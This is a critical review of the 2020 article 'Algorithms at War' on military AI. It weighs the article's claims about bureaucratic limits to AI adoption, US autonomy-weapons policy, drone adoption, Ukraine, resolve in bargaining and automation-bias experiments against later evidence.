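# "Algorithms at War" (2020): Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo on the limits of military AI

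## What the article set out to explain

*Algorithms at War*, by Benjamin Jensen, Christopher Whyte and Scott Cuomo, is about how artificial intelligence is likely to change military power. The authors argue that armed forces will adopt AI within large bureaucracies, and that human judgment will still shape how they use it, sometimes through assumptions written into code. They expect bureaucracy and human judgment to slow adoption and distort the benefits. They conclude that the institutions that will use AI are a more serious source of risk in war than any near-term application of the technology. *International Studies Review* published the article online on 24 June 2019 and in print in 2020 (volume 22, issue 3, pages 526–550).

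Jensen was then a professor of strategic studies at Marine Corps University. According to his curriculum vitae, he was also an Army Reserve officer, a fellow of the Atlantic Council and, from May 2019, a research director for the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was drafting a national cyber strategy. He did not join the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, until October 2021. Whyte was an assistant professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, and Cuomo was a Marine infantry officer.

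Two of the article's three authors worked for an armed service, and none of them was hostile to AI. In *Wargaming with Athena*, Jensen, Cuomo and Whyte (2018) had described a wargame platform that Jensen's team was building at Marine Corps University. The team wanted to record how officers make decisions and use the data to test AI advisers. The three already believed that new technology alone wins nothing, and they called the challenges of integrating AI "daunting".

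"Algorithms at War" is a conceptual essay with no new dataset or experiment. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo draw on existing scholarship on military innovation, bureaucracy and the psychology of leaders, along with government documents and press reports on the AI programmes of the time. With this method they can show that certain obstacles held back earlier technologies, but they cannot measure how strongly the same obstacles will hold back AI. They call for experiments on how people come to trust AI systems.

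Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo wrote against two camps. The first campaigned against autonomous weapons. In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed a United Nations meeting a seven-minute fictional film about "slaughterbots", cheap drones that anyone can buy and that governments and private groups use to kill opponents anonymously. The film went viral and echoed warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The second camp, defence planners, expected AI to secure a lasting military advantage. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Planners in the United States spoke of a "Third Offset", a plan to open a gap in capability wide enough to deter conventional war.

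The camps disagree about whether to welcome military AI, but both tend to assume that an armed force gains the abilities of its machines more or less directly. Jensen and colleagues dispute that assumption and warn that both camps risk exaggerating the threat and so distorting defence budgets. Their argument works better against the planners than against the other camp, because the bureaucracy that slows down the US Navy doesn't slow down a private group with a box of cheap drones. They also concede that even armed forces may adopt drone swarms quickly, since swarms fit existing procedures for precision strikes.

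### Military power, hardware and software

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo define military power as a state's use of organised violence, whether to fight battles or to put pressure on its enemies. Following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, they divide it into hardware and software. Hardware is the technology a force fights with. Software means the organisational processes that put the hardware to use, rather than computer code. These processes include doctrine (official guidance on how to fight), training and recruitment.

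Their example is the aircraft carrier. A navy that builds one gains an advantage over its rivals only when it has also decided what the ship is for, recruited and trained the people to operate it, and fitted it into a wider system of naval warfare. The authors cite Stephen Biddle's work on land war to make the same point. Biddle attributed victory to the systematic use of cover, dispersion, small independent units and the combination of different arms, rather than to weapons alone.

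From this they infer that the way a force integrates AI will probably matter as much as the technology, and the rest of the article depends on that premise. It treats organisation and technology as equal sources of *power*, which does not by itself support the conclusion's stronger claim that institutions are the greater source of *risk*. The terms "hardware" and "software" are also a little awkward for AI. An AI program counts as hardware even though it is code, and when it drafts plans or advises a commander, it does work that used to belong to the software side.

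### Machines that learn, sense and move

"Algorithms at War" sorts AI into machines that learn, sense and move. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo then ask what each could do at three levels of war, which they take from US military doctrine. The tactical level covers individual battles and engagements. The operational level covers campaigns, which connect those battles to national objectives. The strategic level concerns how a state uses its instruments of power to pursue its interests. The levels matter to the argument because Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo regard AI's tactical and operational benefits as clear but its strategic effects as uncertain.

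Machine learning programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or recommendations. At the tactical level, such a program might warn a unit of a likely attack. At the operational level, it might forecast which supplies will be needed. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo note that a US destroyer carries fifty-six Tomahawk cruise missiles and cannot reload at sea. It may sail for days to reach a port and then spend another day or two loading. Software that anticipated demand, as Amazon does with its customers, could shorten the wait. At the strategic level, a program could predict which forces will be ready to fight and help the defense secretary weigh spending on readiness against spending on new equipment.

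They also point to wargames, in which officers can practise against a machine. In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 defeated teams of human players at a national competition in China. The authors misprint the score as "7 to 1.222". Their source, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) by Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, gives it as 7 to 1, followed by the endnote number 222. Kania gave the same score in China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), and added that Prophet won another round in December 2017 by three to one. She cautioned that real combat is far more complex than these games.

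It is not clear that Prophet learned anything. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), from the institute that built Prophet, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, report that most programs in Chinese wargame contests since 2017 followed rules that people had written from the experience of human players, with no training on large amounts of data. They do not describe how Prophet 1.0 worked, but it may well have belonged to this older, rule-based kind of AI. They also explain that wargames are hard for programs that do learn because each side sees only part of the board, the sides are unequal, and dice affect every exchange of fire. The institute's later program AlphaWar did learn, from human strategists and from games against itself, but Chen reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that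 it trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons.

Sensing machines recognise images, speech and the meaning of text. The authors' main example is language analysis for influence campaigns. A Marine battalion in Afghanistan could gauge local opinion from recorded meetings, radio broadcasts and social media. At the operational level, software could write propaganda for particular audiences and even choose a typeface to suit them. Their strategic example starts with Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which relied on fairly crude methods. They suggest that the next campaign could predict which inflammatory stories a given user is likely to pass on, write stories to match and spread them through automated accounts. The forecast was shrewd, but the evidence for it was thin, since the only text generator they mention is a Microsoft program that wrote news articles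 and Chinese poetry.

Machines that move are vehicles and weapons that use the other two abilities to act in the physical world. The article's example is the US Air Force's Loyal Wingman programme, which pairs uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters. An older jet such as an F-16 flies without a pilot and carries out assigned tasks on its own, while the pilot of a stealthier F-35 controls the mission. This exposes fewer people to danger and lets each person manage more at once.

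The evidence for drone swarms, which the authors place at the operational level, is weaker. They cite a museum exhibit in China that shows a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, and a display of 1,180 coordinated drones over Guangzhou in December 2017. Neither is a weapon, and the authors say nobody knows whether China's military has such a capability. Kania wrote that both the technical sophistication of an earlier 1,000-drone display in Guangzhou and its link to military work were unclear. The authors have no separate strategic heading for machines that move, but they later suggest that a state whose swarm outpaced every defence could hold its rivals hostage in a crisis.

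### Weak points in the technical account

The explanation of how machines learn is the least reliable part of the article. Jensen and colleagues write that they focus on deep learning "over alternatives like supervised learning", but a program can use both at once. Deep learning uses a neural network with many layers, each of which turns the output of the layer below into something slightly more abstract. In supervised learning, which is one way to train such a network, engineers show it labelled examples, measure how far its answers fall from the labels, and adjust its internal settings to reduce the error. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), whose review of the field Jensen and colleagues cite, call supervised learning the most common form of machine learning, "deep or not".

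Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo add to the confusion by misattributing a quotation. They credit the same review with the idea that networks "learn for themselves" by trial and error, solely from rewards or punishments, but the wording comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by David Silver, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Silver was describing reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward, not deep learning in general.

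Because of these mistakes, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo miss a good, technically detailed argument for their thesis that military AI will carry human judgment inside it. In supervised learning, people choose the categories and label the examples, so their judgment shapes an image-recognition system before any soldier uses it. In reinforcement learning, people usually decide what earns a reward. Human assumptions would have fewer ways in if deep learning systems really learned everything from raw data alone.

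Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo are also inconsistent about how general AI systems are. They describe most AI research as aimed at narrow problems, then write that deep learning aims at general powers of inference rather than specific tasks. Soon afterwards they add that AI has trouble with situations unlike those in its past data. Their later argument about strategy relies on this last claim, which is the one technical progress is most likely to undermine.

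The article also predates the military use of large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. By 2024 researchers were using such models in place of human players in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares the models with human experts in a fictional 2026 crisis near the Taiwan Strait between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. Players act as members of the US National Security Council, recommending a response to the president and setting rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly vary the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training.

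A language model in that role does not fit neatly into the 2019 grouping, which put language under sensing and advice under learning, because one model now reads the reports and recommends the response. The three levels of war have lasted better, and McCauley's *Promise or peril?* (2026) still examines military AI in strategic, operational and tactical contexts.

### Two kinds of limit

The errors matter less than they might, because only the first half of the argument is about the technology. The second half is about what can keep a capable machine from increasing military power, and Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo divide these obstacles into two groups.

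The article uses "limits to integration" for the legal, organisational, cultural and technical obstacles to bringing AI into armed forces at all. It uses "limits to calculation" for the ways in which assumptions, bias, uncertainty and politics restrict what AI adds to decisions about war. These include the "ghost in the machine", the article's image for human assumptions hidden in a system whose conclusions its users cannot or do not question. Limits to calculation would remain even if a state overcame the limits to integration. Its leaders could still misjudge what an enemy was willing to suffer, even if its armed forces had every system they wanted.

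## Why armed forces are slow to adopt AI

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo name four limits to integration and later add technical barriers as a fifth. As a set of premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Law and policy restrict how armed forces may use autonomous weapons and AI-driven intelligence.
2. Rival states try to shape those rules to suit themselves.
3. The interests and culture of each armed service filter which systems it adopts.
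4. Individual units improvise with AI, some well and some badly, so adoption is uneven.
5. Fragile communications, cyber attacks and shortages of skilled staff limit what AI can do in wartime.

"Algorithms at War" concludes that armed forces will turn AI into military power more slowly and less evenly than the technology alone would allow. The conclusion could hold even if one or two of its premises were false, since each describes a different obstacle. But Jensen and colleagues do not estimate how much delay each obstacle causes, so almost any pace of adoption would be consistent with their conclusion. A more useful test is whether each obstacle has actually slowed adoption anywhere.

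### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main evidence for the legal premise is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Jensen and colleagues wrongly describe it as a 2017 regulation that "prohibits the development of lethal autonomous systems". The directive contains no such ban, and Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed it in November 2012. The 2017 changes only updated office titles and references.

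It contains an approval process. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, goes through the ordinary purchasing system. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. It can also go through the ordinary system if a person supervises it, it defends a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, and it does not select people as targets. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment can go through the ordinary system too.

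Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that there are plans for realistic tests, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

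The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text but kept the two rounds of approval. It added principles of AI ethics and a working group on autonomous weapons, and extended the exemptions to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose distinction between hardware and software the article uses, was by then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023). Critics of autonomous weapons agreed, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing them.

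The correction greatly weakens the legal premise but doesn't refute it. Two rounds of senior approval can still slow a programme, and may discourage officials from proposing one, but this delay is bureaucratic and the department's own leaders can shorten or waive it. The directive also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to most of the uses that Jensen and colleagues describe, such as forecasting supplies or analysing local opinion. Outsiders can't easily tell how much delay the reviews cause because, as DefenseScoop (2026) noted, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through them.

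The rule is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since the deadline passed in early September. Congress could impose firmer limits by statute, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes one attempt.

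Even existing rules may do little to restrain military AI. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported that officials acknowledged, for an October 2026 audit, that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. This weakens the legal premise more than the misread directive does, since a guideline that people disregard is unlikely to slow them down.

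### Russia, the rules and the 30 percent target

Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to exploit American restraint by using legal limits against the United States in an AI arms race. They infer this strategy because Russian officials called United Nations efforts to limit autonomous weapons premature and unnecessary.

The inference is weak because a state that blocks a treaty also leaves its rivals free to develop the weapons. The strategy would work only if the United States had restricted itself through its own policy, and Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo thought it had because they misread the directive. Russia may simply want the weapons. The international rules are still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups are calling for regulation or a ban.

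The article also reports a Russian target of making more than 30 percent of combat formations autonomous by 2025. Whether Russia met it depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means formations whose machines fight without continuous human control, Russia almost certainly fell short. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the think tank that Jensen joined in 2021, reports that a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike needs three to six people for a single small drone. According to its authors, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, though Russia has come closest. (They later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to square with this.)

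Russia may have come much closer to the target if "autonomous" means only that a formation relies heavily on drones. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The target concerned formations, however, so this share of missions can't be compared with it directly.

### Cavalry, drones and service culture

The premise about service interests has the best historical support. In August 1939, weeks before German armoured forces invaded Poland, advocates of horse cavalry in the US Army were still praising Polish horsemen. They claimed that mounted infantry could stop tanks by shooting at gaps in the armour from 40 to 50 metres. Jensen and colleagues blame this attitude on a conservative officer corps, hierarchy, career incentives and tradition.

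The story shows that a service can defend an obsolete way of fighting long after a better one exists, but not how often this happens, because Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo picked a case in which everyone now knows the traditionalists were wrong. A fair test would also count the technologies that services adopted quickly and the fashionable ones they were right to refuse.

Routines can distort adoption without slowing it. During the Cold War, US planners' settled habits for estimating blast damage from nuclear weapons affected how many weapons they thought they needed, and contributed to a larger arsenal. An armed force could make the same kind of mistake with AI and buy too much of whatever its existing procedures measure.

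Armed drones are a closer parallel to AI. When the article appeared, the aviation branches of the Navy and Marine Corps had resisted adopting even one armed, semi-autonomous aircraft, although the Air Force had flown them for about seventeen years. Marine ground units had been submitting urgent requests for such aircraft since 2004. In early 2018, the Navy Department's head of research and acquisition had to remind both services that they had a "strategic imperative" to exploit uncrewed technology.

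This is good evidence because the services belonged to the same country, worked under the same directive and could buy the same aircraft, so neither law nor technology easily explains the gap. Other possible explanations are that drones that operate from ships are harder to build and that Marines could sometimes rely on Air Force ones. It also matters that one of the article's sources for the dispute is an earlier piece by Cuomo, a Marine infantry officer and so a member of the community that wanted the drones.

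The Air Force had its own sceptics, but Jensen and colleagues credit two generals, Ronald Fogleman and John Jumper, with getting drones adopted despite them. In 2016 the service's Predators and Reapers flew 351,000 hours in support of US forces and carried out more than 3,000 strikes against the Islamic State. The Marine Corps had fewer than a thousand of its 185,000 people in jobs devoted to uncrewed systems, and none of those systems was armed. Flying hours and job counts are not directly comparable, but the Air Force was plainly more committed to uncrewed systems. "Algorithms at War" also says that the Air Force had more pilots for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones, which is implausible for a service with thousands of crewed aircraft.

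Marine Corps leaders did eventually plan for more drone squadrons, starting in 2020, and they went on to buy Reapers, though mainly for surveillance and communications. Resistance therefore seems to have delayed adoption for a long time, perhaps sixteen years from the first requests, but not prevented it. The case is also hard to apply to AI because crews fly Predators and Reapers by remote control. The services were arguing about whether pilots should be in the aircraft, and their resistance to a machine that makes decisions might be stronger or weaker.

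Culture can also push an armed force towards AI. Drawing on Kania's research, Jensen and colleagues write that the American military prefers "centaurs", teams of people and machines with a person in the loop, while the People's Liberation Army (China's armed forces) prefers greater autonomy. They attribute the Chinese preference to comfort with centralised control and a strategic culture that prizes superior information. A headquarters that wants to direct the whole battle may well prefer a machine that follows its program to a junior officer who improvises. The evidence consists largely of statements of intent, which show little about what Chinese units can do. For example, a defence official promised that future cruise missiles will have "a very high level of AI and automation".

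### Improvisation at the front

Jensen and colleagues say the least about improvisation. They expect experiments by individual units to have both good and bad effects on adoption, but give no example involving AI. Ukraine has since become one, and its experience suggests that improvisation can be the fastest way to adopt AI.

Ukraine's main battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. According to CSIS, developers then added functions as needs arose during the war, such as keeping drones out of one another's way, telling friend from foe, analyzing live video with AI, and sending secure messages. Civilian developers built the software that Russian drone units use in much the same way, in response to demand from the front line. Moscow has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old top-down project to connect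 its forces.

This approach creates disorder. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, which would be unmanageable without a shared system like Delta. Ukraine also had two advantages that the US military lacks in peacetime. The war exposed bad software within days, and there were few old systems to accommodate. Ukraine's experience is therefore evidence against the article's prediction of slow adoption, but mainly for wartime. It also suggests that China's preference for central control could be a handicap if the best tools come from the soldiers who use them.

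### A destroyer, its missiles and a cut cable

The article illustrates its technical premise with a destroyer that must return to port to reload its 56 Tomahawk missiles. If the ship fires all of them in the first days of a crisis, the crew reports that the launchers are empty, and staff officers look for a port with missiles in stock. The ship sails there, waits if the missiles have not arrived, and loads them.

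Software modelled on Amazon's would track the ship's position, its orders and the stocks held across the fleet, predict that the launchers will soon be empty, and recommend sending missiles to a suitable port before anyone asks for them. This would save time by ending the wait for stock and perhaps by letting the ship use a nearer port, though the loading itself would be no faster. Directive 3000.09 would not prevent this, because the software is not a weapon.

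The software's weakness is its supply of data. If an enemy disables satellites or cuts undersea cables, the software stops receiving data on which ships have fired and where they are heading, and it may keep sending missiles according to an old forecast. Mistakes would be costly. The article gives a global inventory of 3,000 to 4,000 Tomahawks at about $1.4 million each, which is enough for only 54 to 71 full loads of 56. Spare missiles at several ports look wasteful in peacetime, but a captain can find them without a satellite link. The damage would therefore be greatest if the Navy had trusted the forecasts enough to cut these reserves, as an efficient retailer would.

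Jensen and colleagues raise this danger for any force that reorganises itself on Amazon's model. It is a strong reason to keep reserves and to build software that can work with incomplete data. But predictive supply could still save days whenever communications work, so the danger isn't much of a reason to reject it.

With weapons, poor communications can instead encourage the use of AI. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and jamming that link can make them crash or drift off course. An armed force that expects jamming therefore has a reason to automate more decisions on board the drone. The directive does matter here, because under the 2012 text a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets when it loses contact. A commander who wants it to keep doing so needs an autonomous weapon, and usually the senior officials' approval too.

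Cyber attacks are a further risk. In 2011 malware infected the ground cockpits that pilots at Creech Air Force Base used to fly Predator and Reaper drones over the Middle East, and specialists had trouble removing it. Jensen and colleagues don't claim that the malware stopped any missions. They worry more that the US military struggled to recruit and keep such specialists because its career rules suited other kinds of work.

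### What auditors and analysts found

Later evidence supports that worry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not assigned anyone to define and identify its AI workforce, FEDweek reported. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still announcing new job categories for people who work with autonomous systems.

Recent audits also find slow procurement, but they don't attribute all of it to bureaucracy. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concluded that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out the reforms it had already adopted to buy weapons faster. Some programmes had started on a fast track with immature technology and then fallen behind. In a December 2025 audit, GAO noted that programme offices attributed some delays to problems found in testing, which is meant to catch such faults. These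 audits cover weapons of all kinds, and they suggest that Jensen and colleagues may blame institutions for some delays caused by the hardware.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed. Without those lessons, officials risk repeating earlier mistakes in each new project.

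The services' separate interests show most clearly in how they handle data. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, its intelligence and targeting program, a permanent part of its budget and in effect the core of its plan to connect all its forces. Yet Bondar and Mande report that the Navy, the Air Force and the Army are each building their own system beside it or on top of it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Delta to senators for joining every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon to get its own systems to exchange data. "Algorithms at War" predicted something very close to this, that everyone would adopt AI but each service would adopt its own.

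### Political pressure and commercial suppliers

One could argue, however, that a determined defense secretary with enough money and willing suppliers can get AI adopted even when the services are reluctant. The Trump administration set out to do this in 2026. *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. A related Pentagon group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request rose to roughly $54 billion for 2027.

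The new command is still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial capability by 1 October. The organisers want Congress to grant new powers, but if it does not, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, so the response to slow bureaucracies adds a headquarters and a new branch within each service. Hegseth's desire for a separate command suggests that he shares the view of the services in *Algorithms at War*.

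Commercial suppliers bring ready-made technology, but they can refuse to sell it on the Pentagon's terms, an obstacle that the five premises leave out. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today called "unprecedented coercive actions".

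If the new command has working units by late 2027, the claim that armed forces adopt AI slowly will look weak for drones, though Jensen and colleagues expected drone swarms to spread faster than planning tools. Fast adoption also carries risks. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version cut back testing or human judgment. If political pressure removes those checks, Jensen and colleagues will have been wrong about how long bureaucracy can hold AI back, but their call to restrain irresponsible uses of AI will be more urgent.

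## Why better data does not settle decisions about war

A state whose armed forces have adopted AI must still decide when to fight, whom to threaten and what to believe about its enemy. Jensen and colleagues accept that AI should help in theory. Machines can do work that once needed many people, which lowers the cost of military action, and better predictions and more precise weapons raise its expected benefits. But they doubt that leaders will weigh these costs and benefits correctly, because of the limits to calculation.

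### Old patterns and missing data

A program that learns from past cases works best when a new case resembles them. Jensen and colleagues think this limit matters most at the strategic level, where the question is often what a few leaders intend to do under pressure. AI systems have become much better at unfamiliar problems since 2020, but major crises are rare, each differs from the last, and leaders hide their intentions, so even a very good program has little to learn from.

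Analysts also simplify. In a 1966 study for RAND, a US research institute, Andrew Marshall complained that analysts comparing military forces neglected geography, logistics and training, and treated governments as single rational decision-makers when they are complicated bureaucracies. Analysts count tanks and bombers because they are easy to count, and Jensen and colleagues expect AI to simplify in the same way. A program that ranks two armies by their tanks may miss how many of the tanks were recently repaired, how many have trained crews, and how many suit a war in open desert.

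A program could account for all of this if it had the maintenance and training records, and the article itself proposes software that would forecast the readiness of US forces. The tank example is therefore mainly a warning about enemy forces, whose records are secret. Marshall's point about politics is harder to answer with any data. Maintenance logs don't show whether a government will order its tanks to move, and people still have to choose which comparison matters. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay later made this division between data and judgment central to their work on military AI.

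Old records can also mislead in ways that are hard to notice. "Algorithms at War" gives the hypothetical example of a system that looks for potential combatants in Afghanistan, using data that leaves out women and older people. If soldiers had mostly questioned young men, the program would pick out young men as likely combatants. Soldiers who followed its advice would then question more young men, and the new records would seem to confirm the pattern. More data of this sort would increase the program's confidence in its predictions without making them more accurate.

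The danger grows when nobody checks the output. Jensen and colleagues describe a flawed image-recognition system that passes targets straight to armed drones over a crowded city. Even if it misidentified only one bystander in a thousand, it would mark 200 people as targets in a city of 200,000.

### Leaders who trust their own experience, and enemies who adapt

Accurate data or a program's forecast may still fail to persuade leaders, who also draw on experience and memory. The article cites the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that in 1979 President Jimmy Carter's personal encounters with Soviet leaders affected him more than intelligence estimates of Soviet capabilities. Historical analogies have a similar influence, as in 1965, when US officials used Korea as a comparison when they considered intervention in Vietnam.

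This limit is somewhat at odds with Jensen and colleagues' other worry, that leaders will trust machines too much. Both problems can occur, perhaps with different people or in different crises, but they don't explain when to expect each. Their argument is equally consistent with a president who ignores a sound forecast and a commander who obeys a bad one.

Enemies adapt to whatever works against them. "Algorithms at War" gives the example of an experiment in which the French military and Dutch police used eagles to catch drones. When a program that learns from data succeeds, the enemy's response can make that data obsolete. Once enemies discover that the software recognises convoys, they stop moving in convoys. Human planners have the same problem, so adaptation is a reason to expect AI's advantage to shrink over time, but not a reason to think that people would do better without AI.

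### Resolve, from Cuba to Ukraine

The claim about resolve would hold even if the data were perfect. Resolve is how much a state is willing to suffer or risk for what is at stake in a conflict. Jensen and colleagues argue that AI can change the balance of military power without changing the balance of resolve. A weaker state that thinks its survival is at stake will often resist even a credible threat.

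Simple bargaining theory shows why. Suppose the weaker state values what is at stake at *V*, has a probability *p* of keeping it by fighting, and expects fighting to cause losses of *c*. If it would keep nothing by yielding, it should fight whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. A rival's AI can lower *p* and raise *c*, but when *V* is national survival, *pV* may still exceed *c*. A state that expects more demands after it yields has another reason to fight.

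By the same inequality, the argument would fail if AI pushed *p* close to zero, because even a very determined state would then gain little by fighting. Some writers expect AI to have such drastic effects, for example by giving a state reason to disarm a rival before the rival builds a superintelligent system. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype in such predictions.

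The article's historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy already knew that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. He needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go to protect the launch sites under the threat of nuclear war, and he could not have learned that from more photographs. But the example is less clear-cut than the article suggests. American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, and better data about those would have changed their estimate of how dangerous an invasion might be.

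In their other example, which was hypothetical at the time, Jensen and colleagues argued that Vladimir Putin could mobilise an autonomous motorised rifle brigade on Ukraine's border and Ukraine might still refuse to back down, especially if it expected further threats. In early 2022 Russia massed well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine. Ukraine did not give in, Russia invaded on 24 February, and Ukrainians went on fighting for years.

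Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports the general claim that a stronger army can't count on a weaker state to yield. It provides little evidence about AI, because the massed troops were not autonomous and Russia had no clear lead in the technology. Ukraine's refusal to yield before the invasion doesn't prove resolve either, because its leaders publicly doubted that a full-scale attack was coming and could not grant some of Russia's demands, such as limits on NATO. Its resistance after the invasion is better evidence of resolve, although that also depended on Western weapons and Russian mistakes.

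The war in Ukraine only partly supports the article's view of prediction. US intelligence correctly forecast the attack, even though the article treats a leader's intentions as especially difficult to predict. But American analysts badly underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight, which is the kind of error one would expect if the article is right about resolve.

### The ghost in the machine

The article's "ghost in the machine" is a human assumption buried in an AI system whose users cannot or do not question its conclusions. The danger requires both the hidden assumption and the unquestioning users, because users can dispute an assumption they can see, and a hidden one does less harm if they routinely check the system's conclusions against other evidence. Jensen and colleagues sometimes use the phrase more loosely, even for AI as a whole, but their argument depends on this narrower meaning.

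Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo cite the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for the phrase "the ghost in the machine", which he used in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to mock the idea, associated with Descartes, that the mind is a separate, immaterial thing that controls the body. In "Algorithms at War", the ghosts are real things that people put into the machine.

The idea also differs from automation bias, which describes only the user's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Someone can show this bias towards a machine whose only fault is a broken sensor, and a careful officer without it can still be misled by an assumption that doesn't appear on the screen.

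Suppose a system warns a commander of enemy attacks. It raises the alarm in nine out of ten crises that lead to an attack, and also in one out of ten that do not. If one crisis in a hundred leads to an attack, only about 8 percent of the alarms are genuine. If one crisis in ten does, half of them are, even though the sensors are identical. The probability the system reports therefore depends on how common its designers assumed attacks to be, and the commander may see only the final percentage.

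The commander could ask where that percentage came from if there were a day to decide, but there are only ten minutes, and missiles may already be on the way. Jensen and colleagues suggest that leaders may also hesitate to question plausible intelligence for fear of acting unethically, since ignoring a true warning could lead to deaths. Faster systems leave even less time to question a warning, and automation can turn a doubtful one into action before anyone has thought it through.

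The article proposes education, accountability and restraints on use as remedies. Soldiers, commanders and civilian leaders should learn when to question a system's output. Armed forces should also make planners and operators use AI within limits that allow oversight, even if this makes narrow systems narrower. In the example, a trained commander would know to ask about the system's assumed rate of attacks, and a restraint could prevent the warning from triggering a strike automatically. Jensen and colleagues hope such controls would also make a state's signals clearer to its rivals.

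Accountability is the least developed remedy, because the article does not say who should answer for a bad decision. A badly designed rule could backfire. If officers expect to be punished for overruling a machine when it is right, but not for obeying it when it is wrong, they will obey it. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which Jensen wrote with two colleagues, later added routine testing of AI models as a remedy. Tests could expose some hidden assumptions before any commander has to rely on the system.

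### Two experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the user's side of this mechanism by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

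People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in harder rounds, which fits the idea that pressure increases reliance on machines, though the effect is small.

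These figures count people who corrected a mistake along with people who made one, so they do not measure automation bias directly. In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two groups. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

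In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent when they counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets were therefore less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, which gives some support to the article's case for education.

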